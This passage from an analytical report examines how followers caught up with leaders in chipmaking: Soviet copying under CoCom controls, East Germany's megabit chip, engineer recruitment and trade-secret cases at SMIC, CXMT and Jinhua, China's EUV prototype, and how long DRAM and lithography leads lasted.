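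ASML has also kept its lead through technology changes like those that brought down Kasper and Perkin-Elmer. It moved from dry scanners to immersion and then to EUV, and in 2023 it shipped the first EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.55. Its customers had a direct interest in its survival. Unlike the chipmakers that had funded GCA's research, Intel, Samsung and TSMC also ordered the machines whose development they helped fund.

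ASML's lead is expensive to maintain. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 gives research spending of €4.7 billion on sales of €32.7 billion. A company hoping to compete would have to match much of that spending before selling anything. A government can accept such losses more easily, but it would also need the suppliers' knowledge.

VerWey says that 5,000 suppliers provide the parts of an EUV machine and that ASML makes only about 15% of the machine itself. The supplier figure is probably too high for one product, since ASML's own count of 5,100 covers suppliers to the whole company. Many of these suppliers may also be replaceable, though Zeiss is the clearest exception. In the 1980s Zeiss sold lenses to GCA and Hitachi as well as ASML, but it now works exclusively with ASML, which bought nearly a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for the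 newest EUV machine contain about 65,000 parts, take a year to build and draw on 25 years of joint development.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that people who work on the light source often don't know how the optics work. The division of labour he describes is real, though he has a commercial interest in making the machine sound hard to copy. An engineer who leaves ASML takes knowledge of one part of the machine, and Zeiss has much of what a competitor would need to know about the mirrors.

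## Did the Soviet bloc replicate chips under embargo?

The Soviet bloc replicated many Western chips, usually several years after the originals, but it could not match Western production volumes or costs. Unlike the firms that overtook GCA, Nikon and the Japanese memory makers, Soviet factories could not legally buy the best foreign tools. Their history is therefore the closest precedent for China's, though an imperfect one, because the Soviet economy had serious weaknesses that no embargo had caused.

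### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. Most NATO countries and Japan joined, and the committee met in Paris until 1994. Its controls covered China as well as the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty basis and no power to punish anyone, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members made decisions unanimously and carried them out under their own laws. American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

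CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses, including electronics and computers. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by 1958. The embargo did not cover everything needed to make chips. Before 1980, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make wafers.

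A member could also ask CoCom to approve a single sale of an embargoed item. The value of these approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up 63% of the later figure. CoCom received 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected only 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, though American companies had filed more than a third of all requests. Companies may not have requested sales they expected CoCom to block, so the low refusal rate doesn't prove that the embargo was weak.

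Enforcement was uneven. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* says that governments interpreted the technical limits differently. When a rule was unclear, American firms tended to refuse an order, while foreign firms were more likely to ship it. A French company sold semiconductor technology to Poland. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) says that American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. In the best-known violation, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba first refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* considers the case unusual because the sellers did not route the machines through a third country.

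### Zelenograd and the decision to copy

In the early 1960s the Soviet government built a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow. Asia Times (2022) traces the proposal to Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring and fled to the Soviet bloc. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, backed them. Barr and Sarant knew radar and military electronics, but they had left America years before anyone made an integrated circuit, so they could not have brought the know-how to make one.

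CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) traces the copying to an early Texas Instruments chip that Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, brought home from a year of study in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, told his engineers to copy it. In 1967 the government likewise adopted the design of IBM's System/360 for its computers. Soviet engineers took longer to copy that machine than IBM had taken to develop it, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987).

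Many of the copies were close. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor even kept part of the American model number. But the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) notes that Soviet engineers usually had to adapt American designs to their own fabrication processes, and that they designed some chips themselves.

### What Soviet agents and traders acquired

In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a directorate to obtain Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were working on this worldwide. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes two programmes. One collected documents and single samples for weapons designers to study. The other bought production equipment in quantity, often through private traders who falsified licences or set up dummy companies.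 American officials had identified more than 300 such firms in over 30 countries.

From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. Not all of it was under export controls, so the total overstates how much got past the embargo. One year's illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and 10 mask aligners. Traders may also have shipped as many as 100 million finished chips a year to the bloc.

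The Defense Department largely credited this equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The department was arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress Soviet success. But the CIA independently put the gap in microprocessors at 4–6 years too, by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent products.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

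I have found no direct estimate of the lag in chips for the 1960s.

The closest evidence is about computers. CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that Soviet factories built about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States, and were still using obsolescent transistors. The table gives later estimates, including one from 1983 in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

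| Date | Soviet lag, in years | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10–12 | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1983 | About 5, but up to 15 in parts of computing | Technology for future weapons | CIA, 1983 estimate |
| 1984 | 4–6 | First deliveries of microprocessors | CIA, 1985 report |
| 1984 | 3–5 | First deliveries of working-memory chips | CIA, 1985 report |
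| 1985 | 4–6 | Microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1987 | At least 3–4 | Series production of chips | CIA, 1987 report |

These figures understate the Soviet lag in high-volume manufacturing. In 1987 Soviet fabs still had low yields on the 64K DRAM, which Japanese firms had produced in volume since 1981, so by that measure the lag was at least six years. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000.

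The armed forces often needed only small numbers of chips. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and Soviet designers put new chips into weapons while the chips were still prototypes. The shortages affected civilian industry and the bloc's smaller members.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany tried to build an advanced memory chip and many of the tools to make it. Its machinery exporters were losing sales because their electronics were outdated. The ruling Politburo ordered a one-megabit chip in February 1986, according to the German weekly Jungle World. A research centre in Dresden developed it with Carl Zeiss Jena, the East German counterpart of the Zeiss company that now makes ASML's optics.

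The engineers soon found that they could not use Siemens and Toshiba designs, which did not fit East German production equipment. Zeiss Jena and a Dresden toolmaker, Elektromat, therefore built electron-beam writers, coating machines, etchers and other lithography equipment for the project. On 12 September 1988 Zeiss Jena presented the chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. Some of the staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*.

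Toshiba had by then been mass-producing its one-megabit chip for two years and was developing the next generation. DDR Museum's *GDR 1 Megabit Memory Chip* says that each East German chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Low yield alone could explain that gap only if at most one chip in a hundred worked. Part of the gap probably came from tiny production runs, which spread the cost of the special tools over few chips.

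The prototype did show that a small country under embargo could build enough of its own equipment to make an advanced chip within three years. A military programme that needed a few hundred chips might have paid the price, but a machinery exporter could not afford it. Samsung had turned its own one-megabit chip into a commercial product with imported machines and foreign customers. East Germany had neither, and the state collapsed before its engineers had much time to reduce the cost.

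### Why the bloc stayed behind

The strongest evidence that the embargo was not solely to blame comes from a factory the Soviet Union bought legally. A Japanese company built a complete plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an older type that stored data in magnetically coated wires. The company handed over the plant in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity. In a 1985 report, the CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The purchase was also badly timed, since the Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

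Yerevan's problem was typical of Soviet plants. Managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, so they avoided new products that might interrupt output. They couldn't easily replace a bad supplier. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about one another's work, and some designs had to be reworked before a factory could produce them. Even the Defense Department, in its case for stricter controls, named weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West as the main reasons the Soviet Union depended on foreign technology.

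The lack of civilian customers made these problems worse. American manufacturers told the CIA that high volumes had helped them find the faults that ruined most chips. On the DRAM industry's usual learning curve, a producer with a hundredth of its rival's experience has costs about nine times as high. The Soviet Union also spread its small output over at least 20 types of microprocessor. Korea's success suggests that a follower does not need a large home market if it can sell abroad, but the Soviet bloc largely could not.

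Copying itself caused delays. The CIA estimated in 1987 that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production, by which time a new generation was usually on the way. The Defense Department expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing process. But copying can't explain why yields stayed low after a design was finished, and Samsung caught up even though it also began with other companies' designs.

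Evidence also suggests that the embargo mattered. Soviet collectors satisfied only about a third of the weapons designers' requests each year. The CIA cites an estimate that Soviet fabs could have made more than ten times as many chips in the same space with American equipment and processes, though this doesn't separate the effect of missing machines from that of missing skill. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls and was therefore judging his own programme, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* credits export controls with a critical role in the West's victory.

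These causes are hard to separate. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls on computers led to changes in Soviet technology policy in the 1960s, so the embargo may have influenced the decision to copy. Most plausibly, planning and the shortage of customers kept volumes and yields low, copying delayed each chip by about three years, and the embargo made all of this slower and more expensive. No Soviet-type economy had free access to Western chipmaking tools, so nobody can say how much smaller the gap would have been without CoCom.

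### How China differs

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom. Lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce. A determined target obtains much of what it wants despite the controls. The leading country also falls out with its allies, as Washington did in the early 1980s when it tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet pipeline. They expect the same problems with China, where conditions are less favourable for controls. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They also think Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at using the technology they obtain.

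The best-supported difference between China and the Soviet bloc is China's large market. Lind and Mastanduno note that Chinese factories supply about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries. Making these products doesn't teach companies how to make chips, but Chinese companies also sell electronics that need chips. In 2023, for example, Huawei released the Mate 60, a smartphone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. Sales like these give Chinese chipmakers production experience that Soviet fabs lacked. The advantage is smaller for lithography machines, which only a few dozen companies buy, although Chinese fabs that cannot import them have a strong reason to help a local supplier.

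Years of open access also matter, because Chinese fabs could learn on imported tools, as Korean fabs had. The Soviet Union had thousands of Western machines, but owning them was not enough. China's advantage is that it bought complete production lines openly, and the manufacturers helped install and run them. A fab learns how to use a scanner from that experience, but much less about how Zeiss makes its lenses.

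The effect of private ownership is harder to isolate. Competing firms have better reasons to improve yields than Soviet managers did, but the Soviet bloc lacked both private firms and a large consumer market, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. Engineers with foreign training clearly helped Korea. China has many more of them than the Soviet bloc had, and Huawei has recruited former employees of ASML and American toolmakers. But most of the know-how that returning engineers brought to Korea was about making chips rather than the machines that print them.

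China has one disadvantage that the Soviet bloc did not. Soviet buyers wanted furnaces, crystal growers and mask aligners that several companies made and hundreds of traders could resell. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and its engineers have to assemble and adjust each one at the customer's factory. A dummy company might obtain spare parts or an older tool, but it would find it very hard to secretly buy a working EUV machine and keep it running.

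## How far do hired engineers and stolen secrets take a follower?

A country that cannot buy an EUV machine can still hire people who helped build one. Chipmakers have long recruited their rivals' engineers, and courts have found that some recruits brought confidential documents. These transfers have probably saved several followers years of work, mostly when the follower could also buy the machines it needed. There is less evidence that such transfers help a follower build the machines itself.

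### What a recipe leaves out

A DRAM fab works from a process recipe, which lists every manufacturing step with the machine and settings for each. Samsung's recipe for its 18 nm DRAM has about 600 steps, and Samsung spent five years and well over a billion dollars working it out, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). A competitor with a copy could avoid repeating most of Samsung's failed experiments.

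But a copied recipe is not enough to make good chips. One of the hardest steps is etching the deep, narrow holes that hold the memory cells' capacitors. The recipe gives the gases, pressure, temperature and time, but residue builds up on the chamber walls and gradually changes the chemistry, and two machines of the same model rarely behave identically. Even with the correct settings, a fab can get holes that are too narrow at the bottom. It may find the dead cells only weeks later, when it tests the finished wafers, and a fault in the lithography or in an earlier film could equally have caused them. An engineer who has seen that pattern of failures before knows which chamber to check, while a team without that experience may spend months ruling out other causes.

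Small errors matter because there are so many steps. If each of 600 steps independently leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, about 55% survive the whole process (0.999⁶⁰⁰). At 99.5% per step, only 5% survive. A stolen recipe can bring a follower close to the right settings, but the last half a per cent at each step depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people have that documents do not fully record.

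No single engineer has all of that knowledge. A Taiwanese lawyer quoted in Newmoney's *Μέσα στον πόλεμο για τα ταλέντα στον τομέα των μικροτσίπ* thinks it extremely unlikely that one person could reproduce a whole production line at another company. Followers therefore tend to hire groups, or a senior person who will attract others.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, obtained much of its first technology legally. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT licensed the patents of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led development work at Qimonda. He could tell CXMT's engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep, and how to turn a memory cell that worked in the laboratory into a product. Wang, Xie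 and Patel consider the people more valuable than the documents, though they cannot measure the contribution of each.

### Japanese engineers at Samsung

In the 1980s, Japanese engineers flew to Korea at weekends to advise Samsung and were back at their own companies on Monday. The trips did not lead to a landmark court case, and most accounts of them come from the recollections of people in the industry, so the number of engineers is uncertain. The engineers mainly provided advice. Samsung had imported much of the same equipment they used at home, so they could look at a fault on its production line and suggest a cause.

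The visitors only partly explain Samsung's rapid catch-up in DRAM, which also owed much to licensed designs, returning Korean engineers and a quick move to mass production. The weekend advice would have helped most with low yields in a new fab, where Samsung had the least experience of its own.

### TSMC's engineers at SMIC and Samsung

SMIC began in Shanghai in 2000 and recruited heavily from Taiwan, where its founder, Richard Chang, had run a foundry that TSMC bought. SMIC was producing chips within two years. TSMC sued in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees and obtained TSMC's trade secrets through some of them. The companies settled in 2005, when SMIC agreed to pay $175 million, so no court ruled on those first allegations.

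TSMC sued again in 2006, claiming that SMIC was still using its secrets. A California jury found in 2009 that SMIC had misappropriated trade secrets and broken the earlier settlement. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC shares and warrants worth about a tenth of the company, and Chang resigned.

SMIC could hardly have started production so quickly without experienced people, but it did not stay close to TSMC. It began selling 28 nm chips in 2015, about four years after TSMC, and struggled with their yield. Knowledge taken from a rival goes out of date when the rival moves to the next node, and SMIC had not yet built a research organisation that could keep up.

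Liang Mong-song's career is a better test of what a senior engineer can do for a follower. Liang was one of TSMC's research directors until 2009. He taught in Korea and joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete period had ended. TSMC sued him, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then, Samsung, which had usually been behind TSMC in contract manufacturing, was mass-producing 14 nm chips. It had started a few months before TSMC began mass production on its comparable 16 nm process. The order did not settle how much of Samsung's process came from TSMC. Samsung was one of the world's largest chipmakers, with its own research staff and access to every tool on the market, so Liang may have saved it a year or two, but he did not build its process alone.

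He became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that he and the engineers he brought with him made SMIC a global player. SMIC started 14 nm production about two years after he arrived, and outside analysts found a 7 nm chip from its fabs in 2022. TSMC reached those generations in 2015 and 2018, so SMIC stayed roughly four years behind. The gap in high-volume manufacturing was larger, because TSMC's dates are for large-scale production and SMIC's first output was small. Still, keeping the gap from growing was an achievement once SMIC had lost any chance of buying EUV machines.

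Hiring an equally famous engineer did not save Wuhan Hongxin, a weaker company. Chiang Shang-yi, who had led TSMC's research and been Liang's superior, became its chief executive in 2019. The company planned to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips, but it ran out of money the following year and never produced any.

### Jinhua and Micron's documents

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, was one of several Chinese firms that set out to make DRAM in 2016. It relied on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop the process. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) says that an employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took about 900 confidential documents with him to UMC, which tried to use the information in its work with Jinhua.

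UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to stealing Micron's trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua denied wrongdoing, and an American judge acquitted it in 2024.

Jinhua had stalled long before the acquittal. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it without a licence, shortly before the Justice Department made its charges public. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project. The factory had been months from its planned start of production. When the tools and the people left, Jinhua lost any time that Micron's documents might have saved it.

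The order that stopped Jinhua cut off American equipment and service more than five years before the verdict, so it did not depend on proof in court. But the case doesn't show the effect of losing American tools alone, because Jinhua lost its technology partner, UMC, at about the same time. Even with a complete fab, Jinhua might have struggled to finish developing the process without UMC's engineers.

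### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

CXMT also began in 2016, in Hefei, and recruited many former Samsung employees, including Jeon, who planned equipment purchases. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison for taking part in leaking nationally protected technology, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Jeon had denied the charges but confessed during his appeal. That October the Seoul High Court upheld his conviction but cut the sentence to five years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. The judges noted that he had not worked directly on chip development and that his testimony had helped in a related case.

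The stolen document was the 18 nm recipe. Investigators found that Park, a Samsung engineer who had worked on the process, copied its specifications onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports Jeon's account that CXMT's own first recipe was incomplete, but that after Park joined, the company quickly finished a 615-step version and barely changed the order of the steps afterwards.

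Twelve pages can't hold much detail on 600 steps, so Park's experience was presumably needed to fill the gaps. He and his notes arrived together, so it's impossible to say how much either would have helped alone. Jeon also testified that in 2018 CXMT ordered the equipment for a whole production line at once, for about 1.5 trillion won (more than $1 billion). He said nobody would do that without a recipe that was sure to work, so he was certain the recipe was Samsung's. His reasoning is plausible, but he handled investment rather than the process, and he was seeking a shorter sentence.

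Several of the most serious claims remain allegations. Jeon said in a written statement that CXMT's chief executive at the time, David Wang, threatened to report Korean employees to their own government if they did not hand over Samsung's recipes. Park is a fugitive and has not stood trial. Yang, a former Samsung executive who led CXMT's second development team, and several of its team leaders are still on trial. Most of the other defendants say that they didn't know anyone had stolen the recipe, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. If so, CXMT got much of what it needed from knowledge the engineers carried in their heads, which Samsung could not have protected by searching employees' bags.

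In November 2026, the Supreme Court made final the sentence of six years and four months for Kim, who headed CXMT's first development team, according to 세계일보's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각*. Reports differ on what he took. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*, a Bloomberg report, says the case centred on 18 nm process data and equipment designs. 세계일보, which follows the charges more closely, describes designs for atomic layer deposition machines, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time. It says Kim set up a Chinese toolmaker and hired three people from equipment companies, and that the group used the data to draw up plans in 2023. The two accounts probably overlap, because, according to 채, investigators searching a server in the deposition case found photographs of Samsung's DRAM recipe.

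CXMT began mass production of 18 nm DRAM in 2023, seven years after Samsung. It had started selling chips made with a slightly older process around 2020. Samsung spent five years on development, so the recipe could replace roughly that much work, and a newcomer would probably have needed longer. But CXMT still took years to turn the recipe into high-volume manufacturing. Wang and colleagues estimate that even in early 2026, its newest standard memory cost over 30% more per bit to make than the three leading firms' memory. Older equipment may explain part of that difference.

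CXMT also had an owner that could tolerate years of losses. The Hefei government supplied about 80% of the money for the first phase, and the company had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (more than $5 billion) by the time it made its first annual profit in 2025. A private company with the same recipe and engineers might have run out of cash.

### ASML's former staff

All of these companies were trying to make chips with machines that someone else had built, while China's EUV project is trying to build the machine itself. *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, by the Reuters reporter Potkin, describes a prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when the article appeared in December 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project told Potkin that former ASML engineers had built the prototype, and that copying ASML's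 machines would have been "nearly impossible" without them.

Some of the former ASML employees were recently retired engineers born in China, though Potkin does not say how many former employees there were in total. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, who once headed light-source technology at ASML. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography components while a camera films each desk.

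Secrecy was strict. One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names, and managers told him to call them by those names at work.

The claim that the prototype depended on these people comes from anonymous sources, who can't know what the project would have achieved without them. It is still believable. In a 2021 survey cited by AI Futures Project, seven experts rated talent with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. The prototype's weaknesses also fit what ASML's engineers are likely to know. Its light source works, but its optics are far behind, and ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that these mirrors must be so smooth that if one were the size of the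 Earth, its largest bump would be no bigger than a toy car.

The time saved depends heavily on when the Chinese effort began. AI Futures Project compares the prototype to ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 9 to 11 years after the American EUV consortium started work in 1997. Potkin describes a six-year Chinese programme, which implies a saving of three to five years. But AI Futures Project also considers a 2015 start, which implies almost no saving, and a 2021 start, which implies a saving of five to seven years. Former ASML staff account for only part of any saving, because the Chinese project also had published research, parts from older ASML machines, and the knowledge that EUV works.

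Potkin could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against the former ASML employees on the project, so the courts have not established that they took trade secrets. ASML won an earlier case against XTAL, a Californian company started by former employees of an ASML subsidiary. XTAL sold software that adjusts mask patterns so that they print correctly. A jury found in 2018 that XTAL had stolen ASML's trade secrets, and ASML won a judgment of $845 million in 2019. XTAL filed for bankruptcy. According to court documents that Potkin cites, the former engineer behind it continues to operate in Beijing with government support. ASML rejected suggestions that it had been the victim of a Chinese state conspiracy.

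The theft could have saved a rival years of work on mask software, but not on the scanner that uses the masks. In a separate incident, a former employee took ASML data to China. ASML said the loss was probably not material to its business, but that doesn't show how useful the data was to the recipient.

### Where the follower leapt ahead and where it stalled

Samsung twice caught up with or passed the leader with help from outside engineers, and both times it could buy any tool it wanted. The table compares those two cases with the Chinese ones.

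| Follower | Expertise from rivals | Access to foreign tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung in DRAM, 1980s | Licences, returning Korean engineers, Japanese advisers | Free | Gap fell from four years to about six months |
| Samsung in logic, 2011–15 | Liang Mong-song | Free | 14 nm production slightly before TSMC's 16 nm |
| SMIC, 2000–09 | TSMC engineers and trade secrets | Mostly free | Fast start, then fell behind |
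| SMIC, 2017–22 | Liang and his team | Immersion DUV but no EUV | 7 nm about four years after TSMC |
| CXMT, from 2016 | Qimonda patents, former Samsung engineers, Samsung's recipe | Mostly free until October 2022 | 18 nm DRAM seven years after Samsung |
| Jinhua, 2016–18 | UMC engineers, Micron's documents | American tools cut off in 2018 | Stalled before volume production |
| China's EUV project | Former ASML staff | Older machines and second-hand parts | Prototype, no working chips by late 2025 |

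The most useful comparison is between CXMT and Jinhua, two new, state-backed Chinese companies working on DRAM whose cases both involved an established rival's documents. In 2018 CXMT was ordering equipment for an entire production line, while Jinhua was losing the engineers who serviced its machines. Their different fortunes suggest that Washington could do more to stop a new chipmaker by cutting off its tools than by punishing a theft. The comparison is weaker evidence about China today, because Chinese toolmakers could now replace more of the equipment than in 2018.

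The cases are also a biased sample, because courts and reporters pay attention to followers that became a threat or to thefts that someone discovered. Companies that hired a rival's engineers and failed rarely appear in court records or news reports, so the cases probably make recruitment look more effective than it usually is. Undetected transfers of documents could make stolen secrets look less useful than they are, since observers might credit the follower's own research instead.

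### Can the law keep knowledge at home?

Samsung's employment contracts bar staff from joining competitors for two years after they leave. Taiwanese law limits such non-compete agreements to two years and requires employers to pay at least half the person's average monthly salary throughout. Courts do enforce these agreements. In 2023, a South Korean court blocked a former Samsung DRAM researcher from joining Micron, ruling that two years was not excessive, according to Newmoney.

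Two years is a large part of a chip generation, so the delay helps the former employer somewhat. But Micron does business worldwide and has good reason to obey a Korean court, whereas an engineer working under a false name in China is much harder to reach. Liang waited, and the later order against him expired within months. Some of ASML's former staff had already retired, and European privacy law limits how far the company can track people who leave.

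Criminal law carries heavier penalties. South Korea protects a list of "national core technologies", and its Supreme Court ruled in early 2026 that people who plan to use a stolen secret can also be guilty of leaking or acquiring it. Taiwan introduced criminal penalties for trade-secret theft in 2013, and in 2022 it raised the maximum prison term to 12 years for stealing the most sensitive technologies on behalf of foreign powers. Sentences vary widely. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Seoul court upheld an 18-month sentence for a man who leaked image-sensor technology to Chinese companies while looking for work.

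Punishment often comes too late to protect the technology. Park copied Samsung's recipe in 2016, and Jeon was convicted almost ten years later, when CXMT was already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Jeon had earned about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) from CXMT over six years. Prosecutors say the second team's members earned three to five times their Samsung salaries. Kim's fine, by comparison, was 200 million won. Son and colleagues want courts to be able to ban the use of leaked technology before prosecutors bring charges, but a Korean order would be hard to enforce inside a Chinese fab.

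An import ban might work better. Legal experts cited by TechSpot think Samsung could take the sworn testimony to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports. CXMT would lose American customers but could still supply China, and that supply matters more if the aim is to keep the technology from the Chinese state.

Little direct evidence shows that any of these laws deter people. A rise in prosecutions could mean more theft or better detection. One former Samsung employee told Newmoney that the company tracked where some former employees went, partly to warn those who remained, but he could not show how many stayed as a result. An analyst quoted in the same article says that chipmakers are also raising the pay of engineers with the most valuable knowledge. Higher pay gives a reason to stay to people the courts cannot reach, including those who would take only their experience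 with them.

The US government's rule of October 2022 had the fastest visible effect. It required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs develop or make advanced chips, even if the work involved no American product. American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese fabs within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule worked quickly because large employers could not risk breaking it. Its longer-term effect is less clear, since Chinese fabs could train or hire other people and some individuals could change nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, and his company later listed him as Chinese.

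The rule also does not cover Chinese or Dutch engineers who have no American residence rights, however long they worked at ASML. The Dutch government is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. Screening may stop some people from acquiring the knowledge, but it does not address engineers who already have it.

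## How long did dominance last, and what set the pace of its loss?

In DRAM and lithography, challengers caught up with the leader between 7 and 20 years after its first product went on sale. The range is wide partly because the cases differ and partly because each has several plausible start and end dates.

### Four handovers compared

In the table, parity is the year when the follower's market share matched the leader's. A follower counts as dominant from the first year for which figures or rankings show it far ahead. Each interval starts at the date in the previous column.

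| Handover | Leader's first product | Follower's first comparable product | Parity | Follower dominant | Years from first product to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, US to Japan | 1970 | 1980 (10 years) | About 1981 (1 year) | 1986 (5 years) | 11 |
| DRAM, Japan to Korea | 1980 | 1984 (4 years) | 1992 (8 years) | 2004 (12 years) | 12 |
| Steppers, GCA to Nikon | 1978 | 1981 (3 years) | 1985 (4 years) | 1989 (4 years) | 7 |
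| Lithography, Nikon to ASML | 1981 | 1991 (10 years) | About 2001 (10 years) | By 2024 (at most 23 years) | 20 |

Several of these dates are judgements. Japanese firms also sold DRAM chips before the 64K, but the 64K was the first they released as early as American firms did. Shin says Japan overtook the United States in 1980, while Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, say 1982. The Korean row uses 1992, when Samsung became the largest DRAM maker. Using 1999, when Korea as a country passed Japan in memory chips, would raise the last figure from 12 to 19. ASML must have become dominant well before 2024, the year of the market-share estimate used here.

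The GCA row shows how much the length of a lead depends on the milestone used to mark its end. GCA began selling its stepper in 1978, and Nikon took three years to offer something comparable, releasing its first commercial model in 1981. Nikon drew level in the world stepper market in 1985, and by 1989 it had four times GCA's share of lithography sales. GCA's lead therefore lasted 7 years if it ended at parity and 11 if it ended with Nikon's dominance. It lasted less than a year if it ended when Nikon delivered a prototype in 1978, and 15 years if it ended when GCA went out of business in 1993.

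If Washington had wanted to deny steppers to Japan, the three-year figure would have mattered most, because Japanese chipmakers needed a working machine, whatever its share of the world market. Three years would probably have been an underestimate, because Nikon's customers improved its stepper by running it next to GCA's, which they couldn't have done if they had been denied GCA's machines.

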